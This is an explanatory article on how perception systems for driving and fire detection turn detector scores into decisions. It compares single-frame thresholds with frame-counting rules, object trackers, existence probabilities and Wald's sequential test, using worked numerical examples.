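# Accumulating Evidence over Time versus Single-Frame Thresholds in Safety-Critical Perception

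## Single-frame thresholds and why detections flicker

Safety-critical perception is the use of sensors and software to recognise a hazard and trigger a response, such as braking a car, sounding a fire alarm or delivering a shock from a defibrillator. The sensor may be a camera, a radar or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its data arrive as a sequence of frames, each a snapshot of the scene, and the software has to judge from them whether the hazard is there. It can act on one frame, or wait and combine several. Combining frames removes many false alarms, but waiting for them takes time that the response may need.

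The detector is a model that takes one frame of sensor data and outputs a list of objects, each with a location, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The location is usually a box, which in a camera image is a rectangle. For the three-dimensional detectors used in automated driving, *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes the box with seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. Detectors differ a good deal internally, but the two common families, convolutional networks and transformers, both output boxes with class labels and scores (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026, *Albireo*).

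A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the strength of the signs the network has found. It is generally not a probability, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such detections are real. Detectors also output many boxes with low scores, so users need a rule for which ones to accept. The simplest rule is a single-frame threshold, which accepts a detection whenever its score in one frame exceeds a fixed value. Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold, since the usual benchmark figure averages over a range of them. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that anyone who deploys a detector must settle on one value, such as 0.5.

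### What a threshold trades

A threshold can cause misses, where the system fails to report a real object, and false alarms, where it reports an object or hazard that isn't there. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

Raising the threshold increases misses much more for some detectors than for others. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed 5.5% of them with the threshold at 0, 18.9% at 0.25, 27.5% at 0.5 and 51.3% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, trained on pedestrians, missed 1.2%, 5.6%, 8.1% and 10.8% at the same thresholds. The study counted only misses, so it doesn't show how many false alarms each detector avoided at higher thresholds.

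In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two small public detectors on 4,306 images, with a single decision for each image on whether to raise an alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors missed 17.3% and 8.4% of the images that contained fire or smoke, and raised false alarms on 0.7% and 0.9% of those that did not. Lowering the threshold enough to cut misses to 1% increased false alarms to between 6.7% and 21.9% of clean images, depending on the detector and on how it combined several boxes into one score. Some fires could not be caught at any threshold because the detector drew no box around them, even with the cutoff at 0.001.

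The trade-off between misses and false alarms looks even worse for pedestrians close to a car. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 detectors and looked for the threshold at which each one missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to brake from 30 km/h. They then counted "ghost detections", false alarms with no person near the box. Even the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image at that threshold, or about one every two images. Seven of the detectors missed at least one nearby pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01. The work dates from 2022 and newer detectors are better, but Sandireddy's results show the same steep rise in false alarms as the permitted misses approach zero.

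An engineer can choose the threshold from labelled data instead of habit. Sandireddy did this for a target of 5% misses and got 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other, so the customary 0.5 was too high for both. The method meets the target only on average and only for images like those in the tuning set. When images showed smoke without flames, the detectors caught about 92% and 91% of them instead of 95%, which matters because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. Changes in weather are harder to allow for. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that tuned thresholds on familiar data and applied them to changed conditions such as fog, and finds that neither study's method can guarantee a miss rate there.

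False alarm rates also need a unit, because the same detector can look good in one and bad in another. Papers on detectors mostly report false alarms per frame or per image. A driver cares about the rate per hour, and a person who has to respond to alarms may care most about the share of detections that are false. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also uses a time-based rate, counting events per minute of driving and treating an unbroken run of alarm frames as one event.

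Many false alarms don't affect how the vehicle drives. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planning software's decision, which a phantom car in the next lane may not do. A false alarm that causes a physical action, such as unnecessary braking, is a false activation.

### The best rule for one observation

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result that limits how much any decision rule can get out of the same score. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the object is present than if it is absent. For example, a score that turns up on 8% of real pedestrians and 0.2% of empty spots has a likelihood ratio of 40.

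The best rule for a single observation is to declare an object whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, which is set to give a tolerable false alarm rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same false alarm rate misses fewer real objects.

A threshold on the confidence score is equivalent to a threshold on the likelihood ratio as long as higher scores always correspond to higher likelihood ratios. If a detector gave its highest scores to life-size figures on advertising posters, for example, the score threshold would no longer be optimal.

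The lemma applies to a fixed observation. A better detector can compute a more informative score from the same frame, and a second frame adds information that the first did not contain. Without either, a designer can only move the threshold, which trades missed detections against false alarms.

### Flicker

A threshold also makes detections flicker across a sequence of frames. The detector scores each frame independently, so its score for an unchanged object varies slightly, and the object appears or disappears from the output each time the score crosses the threshold. The term flicker also covers a detection that changes class from frame to frame when the object has not changed. Here are six invented scores for a pedestrian standing still, with the threshold at 0.5.

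| Frame | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | pedestrian |
| 2 | 0.55 | pedestrian |
| 3 | 0.47 | nothing |
| 4 | 0.58 | pedestrian |
| 5 | 0.44 | nothing |
| 6 | 0.53 | pedestrian |

At 30 frames a second, this sequence lasts a fifth of a second, and the pedestrian disappears from the detector's output twice. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would steady this detection, but it would also let in every false object that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The detection of a more distant pedestrian with scores around 0.4 would then flicker instead.

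Taherin and colleagues list partial occlusion, changes in lighting, motion blur and changes in apparent size among the causes of flickering. Wang and colleagues add sensor noise and slight changes in the scene, which a moving car's changing viewpoint constantly produces. The effect of occlusion depends on what is hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found miss rates about 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with about 12 points for upper-body joints and 5 for parts of the head. A person walking behind a parked car is a typical case of lower-body occlusion.

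Some flicker has no visible cause. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) filmed stationary model cars and people, and the number of objects detected still changed between consecutive frames by up to 17.4% of the true count. Removing video compression and then the pulsing of a fluorescent lamp reduced this to 8.7%. They attribute the remainder to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure and gain to make the video pleasant to watch. The flashing lights of an emergency vehicle are a stronger disturbance of the same general kind. The network can also cause flicker. In *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) studied detectors that start from preset anchor boxes. After setting aside blur, occlusion and other obvious causes, they could explain most of the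 remaining brief misses by faulty behaviour at the boundaries of those boxes.

False detections also come and go, often faster than true ones. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) uses "flicker" more narrowly, for a detection that appears in one frame but in neither of its neighbours, and observes that these detections are often false. A rule that looks at one frame at a time can't use this clue, because it doesn't compare neighbouring frames.

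### What single frames cost: a worked example

A hypothetical detector runs at 30 frames a second and reports a pedestrian in 80% of frames when one is in view. At one spot by the road where there is no pedestrian, perhaps only a post of about the right height, it reports one in 5% of frames. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for a frame with a report and 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, for a frame without one.

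An hour contains 108,000 frames, and 5% of them is 5,400 false hits. A car that braked at every one would brake three times every two seconds. A moving car soon passes any one post, but it meets others. Suppose a real pedestrian stands at the spot for 36 seconds of the hour. The detector correctly reports the pedestrian in about 864 frames and raises about 5,350 false alarms in the rest of the hour, so 86% of its detections are false even though it raises a false alarm in only 5% of the frames without a pedestrian.

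The acceptable rate of unintended braking is far lower. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through an example of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it calculates that a collision is imminent. The example comes from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driving functions that depend on complex sensors and software. A car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind, so the example requires unintended braking to be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.

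Suppose the example system is allowed to brake falsely once in 10,000 hours. This limit is reasonable, given that Oboril and colleagues put the human rate of severe accidents at one per 100,000 hours. Ten thousand hours contain 1.08 billion frames, so a system that acts on single frames can make only about one error per billion frames. The example detector's error rate is 54 million times too high.

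Raising the threshold will not close a gap of that size. If the scores of real pedestrians and false objects follow bell curves with the same spread, a plain score threshold is the Neyman–Pearson rule, so no other rule based on a single score can detect more pedestrians at the same false-alarm rate. The 80% and 5% figures put the centers of the two curves about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and that distance determines the detection and false-alarm rates at every other threshold.

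| False alarms per frame | False hits at the spot | Frames in which a real pedestrian is reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 per hour | 80% |
| 0.1% | 108 per hour | 27% |
| 1 in 108,000 | 1 per hour | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1.08 billion | 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.02% |

At the last setting, the detector would report a pedestrian in full view about once in 4,700 frames, or once every two and a half minutes. A better detector would help, but its two curves would have to lie almost seven standard deviations apart to keep the 80% detection rate at that false alarm rate. The bell curves are also a simplification, and real scores can be harder to separate. In Sandireddy's test, one image without any fire scored 0.80 while several with fire or smoke scored 0.00, so no threshold can sort those images correctly.

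According to *Vision Zero* (2019), makers of emergency braking systems tune them for extremely few false alarms and accept more misses, because braking hard in the last seconds before a supposed crash is itself dangerous.

The other option is to wait for more frames, since a real pedestrian will usually reappear and a false detection often will not. But each frame takes a thirtieth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre, so waiting leaves less time to act. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a last-resort brake that requires agreement between consecutive scans to limit false alarms. In trials with traffic crossing the car's path, the brake fired in 1.12% of the 71,497 trials that called for no braking and failed to fire in 24.2% of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided.

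## Counting frames and tracking objects

The simplest way to combine frames is to count detections. A confirmation rule accepts an object only after enough detections, usually at least M in the last N frames, such as 3 in the last 5. Radar engineers developed these rules in the 1950s and 1960s. A radar beam that sweeps past an aircraft brings back a burst of echoes. Random noise can look like a single echo, but rarely like several in quick succession. *Coincidence Techniques for Radar Receivers Employing a Double-Threshold Method of Detection* (Endresen and Hedemark, 1961) describes a receiver that compares the strength of each echo with one threshold, then compares the number of echoes that pass with a second. The paper also describes stricter receivers that count only consecutive pairs or triples of detections. These may resist random interference better, but they shorten the distance at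 which the radar normally detects a target.

### Counting in a window

Suppose a detector reports an object with probability p in each frame, and the frames are independent, so that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next any more likely. The binomial formula then gives the probability of at least M detections in N frames:

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = M, M + 1, ..., N

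Here k is the number of frames with a detection, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from N. For example, three detections can fall among five frames in ten ways.

The detector in the earlier worked example reports a real pedestrian in 80% of frames and a roadside post in 5%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the pedestrian can pass with three detections (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205), four (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410) or five (0.8⁵ = 0.328), for a total probability of 0.94. For the post, the total is about 0.0012. The table compares this rule with three others. Its last column counts new confirmations as the window moves forward one frame at a time, so an unbroken run of frames that satisfy the rule counts once.

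| Rule | Real pedestrian confirmed in one window | Post confirmed in one window | False confirmations at the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 1 in 20 | 5,130 per hour |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 1 in 860 | 69 per hour |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 31 hours |
| 9 of 13 | 90% | 1 in 860 million | 0.8 in 10,000 hours |

The 3-of-5 rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single frame, which no change of threshold could do. But it is slower, because it can't confirm anything before the third frame. It has confirmed 51% of real pedestrians by then, 82% by the fourth frame and 94% by the fifth. The 5-of-5 rule removes far more false alarms, but one missed detection restarts the count, and this detector needs about ten frames on average to produce five detections in a row.

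A longer window that tolerates some misses works better than an unbroken run of detections. The 9-of-13 rule meets the limit of one false braking in 10,000 hours, which the single-frame threshold exceeded by a factor of 54 million. The rule takes 13 frames, or 0.43 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels six metres.

These figures are too optimistic for real video, mainly because neighbouring frames are not independent. If the detector misclassifies a post in one frame, it will probably do so again a thirtieth of a second later. The formula also assumes the same p in every frame. *Optimized Bernoulli Trial Technique for M Out of N Binary Integration* (Golestani and Mallean, 2008) deals with radars that change their pulse rate between looks, so that different clutter interferes each time and the simple binomial no longer holds. A camera on a moving car has a similar problem, because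 a pedestrian usually becomes easier to detect as the car approaches. The calculation then has to sum over the combinations of hits and misses, with a separate probability for each frame.

### One threshold to start, another to continue

A confirmation rule still discards every detection below the score threshold, including the weak ones that a half-hidden pedestrian produces. A system can keep some of these by using two thresholds, a high one to start a track and a low one to continue it. A track is the system's running record of one object's position, velocity, class and history. Once a track exists, a weak detection in the expected place is much more likely to be real than one elsewhere.

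*ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a widely used tracker built around this idea. By default, the tracker splits the boxes in each frame into high-scoring and low-scoring groups at a score of 0.6. It first matches the high-scoring boxes to existing tracks, then tries to match the remaining tracks to the low-scoring boxes. It discards low-scoring boxes that match no track as background, and only an unmatched high-scoring box can start a new track.

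In the flickering sequence from the previous section, only the first of the pedestrian's six scores was above 0.6. By default, ByteTrack starts a track from that score and extends it with the other five. A detector with a single threshold of 0.6 would have reported the pedestrian in only one of the six frames.

On pedestrian videos from the MOT17 benchmark, the method made 159 identity switches, in which a tracker confuses one person's track with another's, while an older tracker made 291. When Zhang and colleagues added the method to a different tracker, CenterTrack's switches fell from 528 to 144.

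The second match uses only box overlap because most low-scoring boxes show someone partly hidden or blurred, which makes comparisons of clothing or shape unreliable. A pedestrian who never scores above 0.6 never gets a track, and a low-scoring false detection close to a real track can prolong that track after the person has left.

### One cycle of a tracker

Both methods depend on knowing which detection in the new frame belongs to which object in the old one. This matching is easy for a lone pedestrian but hard for a crowd. A tracker does it by repeating the same steps for every frame. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) introduced SORT, a tracker that reduced these steps to a minimum. SORT ran at 260 frames a second on one processor core and became the usual starting point for later designs.

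The first step is to predict where each tracked object will be in the new frame. SORT uses the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter keeps a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and moves both forward:

x′ = F x

P′ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The state x is a list of numbers that describe the object. In SORT there are seven: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, its area, its ratio of width to height, and the rates at which the first three are changing. The matrix F contains the motion model, which in SORT assumes constant velocity, so the new position is the old one plus the velocity times the time between frames. The covariance matrix P records how uncertain each number is and how the errors in different numbers are correlated. Q is the uncertainty that each step adds, because a person may speed up or turn. Primes mark predicted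 values, and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix.

When a detection z arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

K = P′ Hᵀ (H P′ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x′ + K (z − H x′)

P = (I − K H) P′

H selects the part of the state that a detection measures, which here is the box but not its velocity. R is the uncertainty of the detection, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The gain K determines how much of the difference between the detection and the prediction, z − H x′, goes into the new estimate.

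Suppose the filter predicts that an object is 2.0 metres along a road, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the detector reports 2.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The gain is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, so the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 2.18 metres. Its standard deviation is 0.24 metres, lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The filter also corrects the velocity, which the detector doesn't measure. An object ahead of its predicted position has probably been moving faster than the filter estimated, and the filter adjusts for this using the covariance between position and velocity in P.

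Before making this correction, the tracker must match detections to tracks. It first applies a gate, which rules out pairs that are too far apart. SORT's gate is a minimum overlap between the predicted box and the detected one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. ByteTrack sets that minimum at 0.2.

An assignment method, usually the Hungarian algorithm, then finds the set of pairs with the greatest total overlap. Suppose track A overlaps box 1 by 0.7 and box 2 by 0.6, while track B overlaps box 1 by 0.6 and box 2 not at all. Taking the best single pair first would match A to box 1 and leave B unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm matches A to box 2 and B to box 1, for a total of 1.2 instead of 0.7.

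Some trackers avoid this all-or-nothing choice. The tracker in *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) corrects each track with all available detections, weighting each detection by the probability that it belongs to that track.

When no detection matches a track, the tracker moves it to its predicted position without correction, and the track's uncertainty grows. This lets a tracker keep tracking a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car, but only for a limited time. SORT deletes a track after one missed frame, partly because its constant-velocity model predicts people's movements poorly. If the person reappears, SORT starts a new track with zero velocity and accepts it only after several detections.

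Later trackers wait longer. ByteTrack keeps a lost track for 30 frames but doesn't output it during that time. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) cites a recommendation to create a track after 0.2 seconds of steady detection and delete it after 2 seconds without any. At 30 frames a second, that is 6 and 60 frames.

The cycle has changed little in ten years. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, started from SORT and added changes one at a time, keeping those that helped on three sets of videos: street scenes, dense crowds and dancers. Their final tracker describes a box by its width and height instead of its area and aspect ratio. It gives more weight to confident detections when it corrects the Kalman filter, compensates for camera movement, compares appearance as well as position, and matches in two stages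 as ByteTrack does. Its HOTA score, which measures out of 100 how well a tracker finds objects and keeps their identities, was higher than SORT's by 5.4 points on the street scenes, 2.2 on the crowds and 10.0 on the dancers.

They also found that confirming a track after two frames instead of three raised HOTA on all three sets, but by less than 0.2 points. This result is a poor guide for emergency braking, because HOTA doesn't count a false track in front of the car as any worse than one on the pavement.

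Other recent trackers use different rules for confirming and deleting tracks. The drone tracker in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) requires several consecutive matches to confirm a new track and deletes it at the first failure, to keep out false detections that last a single frame. The tracker in *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) keeps tracks that have no current detection, so that frequent misses don't cause wrong deletions. *Learning Association via Track-Detection Matching for Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) trains a neural network to do the matching, but its tracker still relies on a gate, the Hungarian algorithm, a minimum number of matches and a limit on lost frames.

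### The probability that an object exists

A count gives every detection the same weight, however reliable the detector is. Many trackers instead estimate the probability that each track corresponds to a real object, called its existence probability, and update it after every frame using Bayes' rule.

Let r be the existence probability before the frame, d the probability that the detector reports the object if it is there, and f the probability of a false detection in the same place if it is not. After a detection, or hit, the rule gives:

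new r = r d / (r d + (1 − r) f)

The probability that there is no object is (1 − r) f divided by the same sum. Dividing the first expression by the second removes the sum and leaves the odds:

new r / (1 − new r) = [r / (1 − r)] × (d / f)

A hit therefore multiplies the odds by d / f, which is the likelihood ratio of a hit. The same steps for a miss give a factor of (1 − d) / (1 − f). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With L = ln(r / (1 − r)), the log-odds, the two updates are:

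after a hit: new L = L + ln(d / f)

after a miss: new L = L + ln((1 − d) / (1 − f))

For the example detector, with d = 0.80 and f = 0.05, a hit adds ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds and a miss subtracts 1.56. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%. The next table shows these updates for the flickering pedestrian, starting from a 1% chance that anyone is there.

| Frame | Detector output | Log-odds | Existence probability |
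|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 | pedestrian | −1.82 | 14% |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.95 | 72% |
| 3 | nothing | −0.61 | 35% |
| 4 | pedestrian | 2.16 | 90% |
| 5 | nothing | 0.61 | 65% |
| 6 | pedestrian | 3.38 | 97% |

A single false detection would raise the probability only to 14%, and a miss in the next frame would lower it to 3%. A system that accepts objects above 85% would accept this pedestrian at frame 4, as the 3-of-5 rule does. If 85% were its only limit, it would also drop the pedestrian at frame 5, so decisions based on existence probability can flicker too. As before, the remedy is a second, lower limit for dropping objects.

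A complete tracker also has to allow for objects that leave the scene, so the tracker on *Solgenia* (2025), a test vessel for autonomous water taxis, lowers each track's existence probability at every prediction, then updates it for a hit or a miss. The size of the reduction can be estimated from data. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) found that pedestrians in the MOT17 videos stayed in view for 7.5 seconds on average. In its model, this means multiplying the probability by about 0.996 per frame at 30 frames a second.

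More elaborate trackers handle whether an object exists separately from which detection matches it. *OptiPMB* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tracks vehicles and pedestrians in three dimensions for automated driving. When the tracker assigns a detection to an existing track, it sets the existence probability to exactly 1, because the assignment presumes that the object produced the detection. It accounts for uncertainty earlier, when it scores and compares the possible assignments. A detection with no earlier track gets a lower existence probability, which depends on how often new objects appear there compared with false detections.

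The accuracy of an existence probability depends on the numbers used to calculate it. Krejčí and colleagues compared a tracker that uses existence probabilities with SORT on seven videos, using an older detector that found 53% of people per frame and added 1.55 false boxes per frame. In total, the tracker with existence probabilities correctly placed 57,975 boxes, about 6% more than SORT's 54,932. But it also produced 14,196 false boxes, almost twice SORT's 7,220.

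The assumptions in its model partly explain the result. The expected number of people in view included many whom the detector could not find, and the model output extra tracks to reach that number. The model also used the same chance of detection for everyone, although in the data that chance depended heavily on how much of a person was visible. A simple counting rule needs no such assumptions, which is a good reason to keep one when reliable figures for d and f are missing.

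Ding and colleagues address the visibility problem by estimating the detection probability separately for each object, according to how hidden it is. A miss then counts less against an object that is more hidden. If the detector finds a fully visible pedestrian in 80% of frames, a miss divides the odds that the pedestrian is there by almost five. For a pedestrian behind a parked car, detected in only 10% of frames, a miss lowers the odds by about 5%, so the tracker keeps the track.

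### Why certainty needs a cap

Log-odds can grow without limit, which makes the estimate slow to respond when the scene changes. Suppose the example detector has watched a pedestrian for five seconds, with 120 hits and 30 misses, bringing the log-odds to 281. If the pedestrian leaves and the detector correctly reports nothing, each frame subtracts only 1.56, so the existence probability stays above 50% for another six seconds.

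Robot maps have the same problem. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes a mapping program that divides space into small cubes and stores the log-odds that each cube is occupied. A laser reading that ends in a cube adds 0.85, and one that passes through it subtracts 0.4. Hornung and colleagues point out that if hits and misses had equal weight, a cube seen empty k times would need at least k occupied readings before the map changed. With OctoMap's weights, it would take 48 occupied readings to reverse a hundred empty ones. A robot could hit a newly parked trolley before its map marked the space as occupied.

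Their solution, taken from earlier work, is to keep the log-odds between −2 and 3.5 (probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97). Three occupied readings then bring a cube's probability of being occupied above 50%, however long it has been empty. The opposite change takes nine empty readings, so new obstacles appear in the map faster than old ones disappear. Hornung and colleagues chose these limits by experiment for mostly static surroundings, and a busy street might need different ones.

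With a cap of 3.5 on the log-odds, the tracker would take three frames instead of six seconds to register that the pedestrian had left. But three misses in a row, which happen about every five seconds with this detector, would also bring the probability for a real pedestrian below 50%. A higher cap makes tracks steadier but corrections slower. The allowance for departing objects has a similar effect, because multiplying the probability by 0.996 at each frame keeps the predicted log-odds below about 5.4.

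### Adding up signals before any threshold

All the methods so far start from the detector's output, after a threshold has removed most of the weak signals. Even ByteTrack works with the detector's boxes. Track-before-detect instead adds up the raw sensor signal over several frames, along each path an object might have taken, and applies a threshold only to the total.

Adding frames together helps because the signal of a real object grows in proportion to the number of frames, n, while independent random noise grows only in proportion to the square root of n. The gap between object and background, measured in standard deviations of the noise, therefore also grows in proportion to the square root of n.

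Adding up the scores from nine frames would widen the gap between the example detector's bell curves from about 2.5 standard deviations to about 7.5. At one false alarm per billion frames, the detector would then detect about 93% of pedestrians. The 9-of-13 rule needed thirteen frames to detect 90% at a similar false-alarm rate, because it reduced every score to a yes or a no and discarded how strong the score was.

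A moving object's signal only adds up if the system shifts each frame to follow the object. Because the movement isn't known in advance, the system has to test many possible paths. If an object can move up to three pixels per frame in each direction, it has 49 possible constant whole-pixel velocities. An image of a million pixels then requires 49 million sums, before allowing for turns or changes of speed. Testing more paths also makes it more likely that noise will add up to something that looks real, so the final threshold has to rise.

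Recent methods search more selectively and combine the sums with the probability that an object exists. *A Track-Before-Detect Trajectory Multi-Bernoulli Filter for Nested Superpositional Measurements* (2026) updates this probability for each possible object directly from the sensor signal. *Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025) adds existence probabilities to a method that treats the sensor image as a histogram.

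The extra computing helps most with faint objects that rarely pass a threshold in any single frame, such as a small boat on radar or a distant aircraft in an infrared image. It helps much less with a pedestrian whom the detector already finds in 80% of frames. It doesn't help while that pedestrian is completely hidden behind a van, because there is no signal to add up.

### How tracks go wrong

Tracking removes many single-frame errors but introduces others that last longer than a frame. For example, when two people pass close to each other, their boxes overlap and the tracker may swap their identities, continuing each track with the other person's detections. The car needs the right velocity for each person, even though it doesn't need to know who they are. After a swap, the tracker may briefly assign a pedestrian stepping into the road the velocity of someone walking away from it.

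Comparing objects' appearance helps a tracker avoid confusing one with another. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) added this comparison to SORT and reduced identity switches by 45%. It helps less when people look alike. On the videos of dancers, Yang and colleagues scored 31.6 with appearance alone, 60.2 with position alone and 62.9 with both.

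A tracker can lose an object's history when the detector changes the object's class. Ding and colleagues' tracker only matches a detection to a track of the same class. Under such a rule, if the detector calls a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next, the tracker starts a new track, which has no reliable velocity and has to restart the count towards confirmation. If confirmation takes three consecutive matches, an object whose class changes every two frames is never confirmed, even if the detector finds it in every frame. This kind of loss contributed to the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A tracker can avoid the problem by matching detections to tracks by position, regardless of class, and keeping a separate running probability for each class.

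A tracker can also keep a track after its object is gone. If it keeps a track for 2 seconds without a detection, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, while the tracker keeps moving the track at its last known velocity. If a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.5 metres per second and stops behind a parked van, the track continues for up to three metres, perhaps into the car's lane, where it can cause a false activation. Deleting tracks sooner prevents this, but if the pedestrian does walk out from behind the van, the tracker has to confirm them again when a delay is most dangerous.

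Velocity is the most error-prone part of a track, because the tracker usually has to calculate it from small changes in position. A box that jumps 10 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second implies a speed of 3 metres per second, faster than most people walk. The Kalman filter reduces this error by applying only part of each jump to the velocity estimate. If it applies 5%, the error is 0.15 metres per second, but the estimate then takes many frames to catch up when a standing pedestrian starts to walk. Some detectors estimate velocity themselves, but Ding and colleagues found those estimates and the estimated headings so noisy that they match detections to tracks by position alone.

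A wrong velocity can also outlast the frames that caused it. Jia and colleagues tested the worst case by displacing boxes in recorded driving videos. On average, two or three bad frames, and sometimes only one, were enough to give the track a false velocity and move it so far off that the object's correct detections fell outside the track's gate. With the recommended settings, the tracker could keep the false track for up to 60 frames, and it did not output the real object again until six new detections had confirmed it.

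## Sequential tests: how much evidence is enough

In the rules described so far, an engineer sets the limits by judgement, such as 3 detections in 5 frames or an existence probability of 85%, rather than deriving them from how many errors the system may make. In a sequential test, the engineer chooses the acceptable error rates and derives the limits from them. After each observation, the test either stops with a decision or continues to the next one.

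### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War to inspect manufactured goods without checking more of them than necessary. It uses the same calculation as the existence probability, but without a starting guess. For each frame, the test adds the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total, S, which starts at zero. The test ends with the decision "object" if S reaches an upper limit, or "no object" if S reaches a lower limit. Otherwise, it continues with another frame.

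Both limits depend on two error rates. One is α, the probability of declaring an object when there is none, and the other is β, the probability of missing an object that is there:

upper limit = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower limit = ln(β / (1 − α))

The test ends at the upper limit with probability 1 − β if an object is present and with probability α if not. The observations that lead there are therefore (1 − β) / α times as probable with an object as without one. S is the logarithm of that ratio, so the upper limit is log((1 − β) / α). The same argument gives the lower limit.

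In the running example, a hit adds 2.77 to S and a miss subtracts 1.56. For a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm probability of one in a thousand, the limits are 6.90 and −4.60. By Wald's identity, the average final value of S equals the average number of frames times the average gain per frame. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) uses this identity to analyse delays. With a pedestrian in view, S gains an average of 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91 per frame. It ends near 6.90 in 99% of cases and near −4.60 in the rest, for an average of 6.78. Dividing 6.78 by 1.91 gives an average of 3.6 frames to reach a decision.

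For a false alarm probability of one in a million, the upper limit rises to 13.81 and the average to 7.1 frames. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore takes 3.6 more frames, or 0.12 seconds at 30 frames a second. The delay grows with the logarithm of the required reliability, so each further tenfold reduction adds about 1.2 frames. Raising a single-frame threshold is a far worse way to reduce false alarms, because the detector soon misses most real pedestrians.

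In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer frames on average, whether or not an object is present. The result covers both sequential tests and tests that fix the number of frames in advance. In the example, a test with a fixed number of frames would need nine to meet both error limits.

The proof assumes that the frames are independent, that they all follow one probability distribution when an object is present and another when it is absent, and that the engineer knows both distributions exactly. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician Tze Leung Lai's work, explains that the proof does not hold for dependent observations. Lai showed that the test is still close to the best possible for many kinds of dependent data, but only as the permitted error rates approach zero. Even then, the test has to use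 the probability of each frame given the earlier ones, because multiplying the frames' separate likelihood ratios would count the same evidence several times.

### Why the real test takes a little longer

The figures of 3.6 and 7.1 frames are lower bounds. According to *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), Wald's formula gives the minimum average for any sequential test with the stated error rates, and Wald's test exceeds it because S rarely lands exactly on a limit. Enumerating the example detector's possible sequences of hits and misses gives true averages of 4.4 and 7.7 frames.

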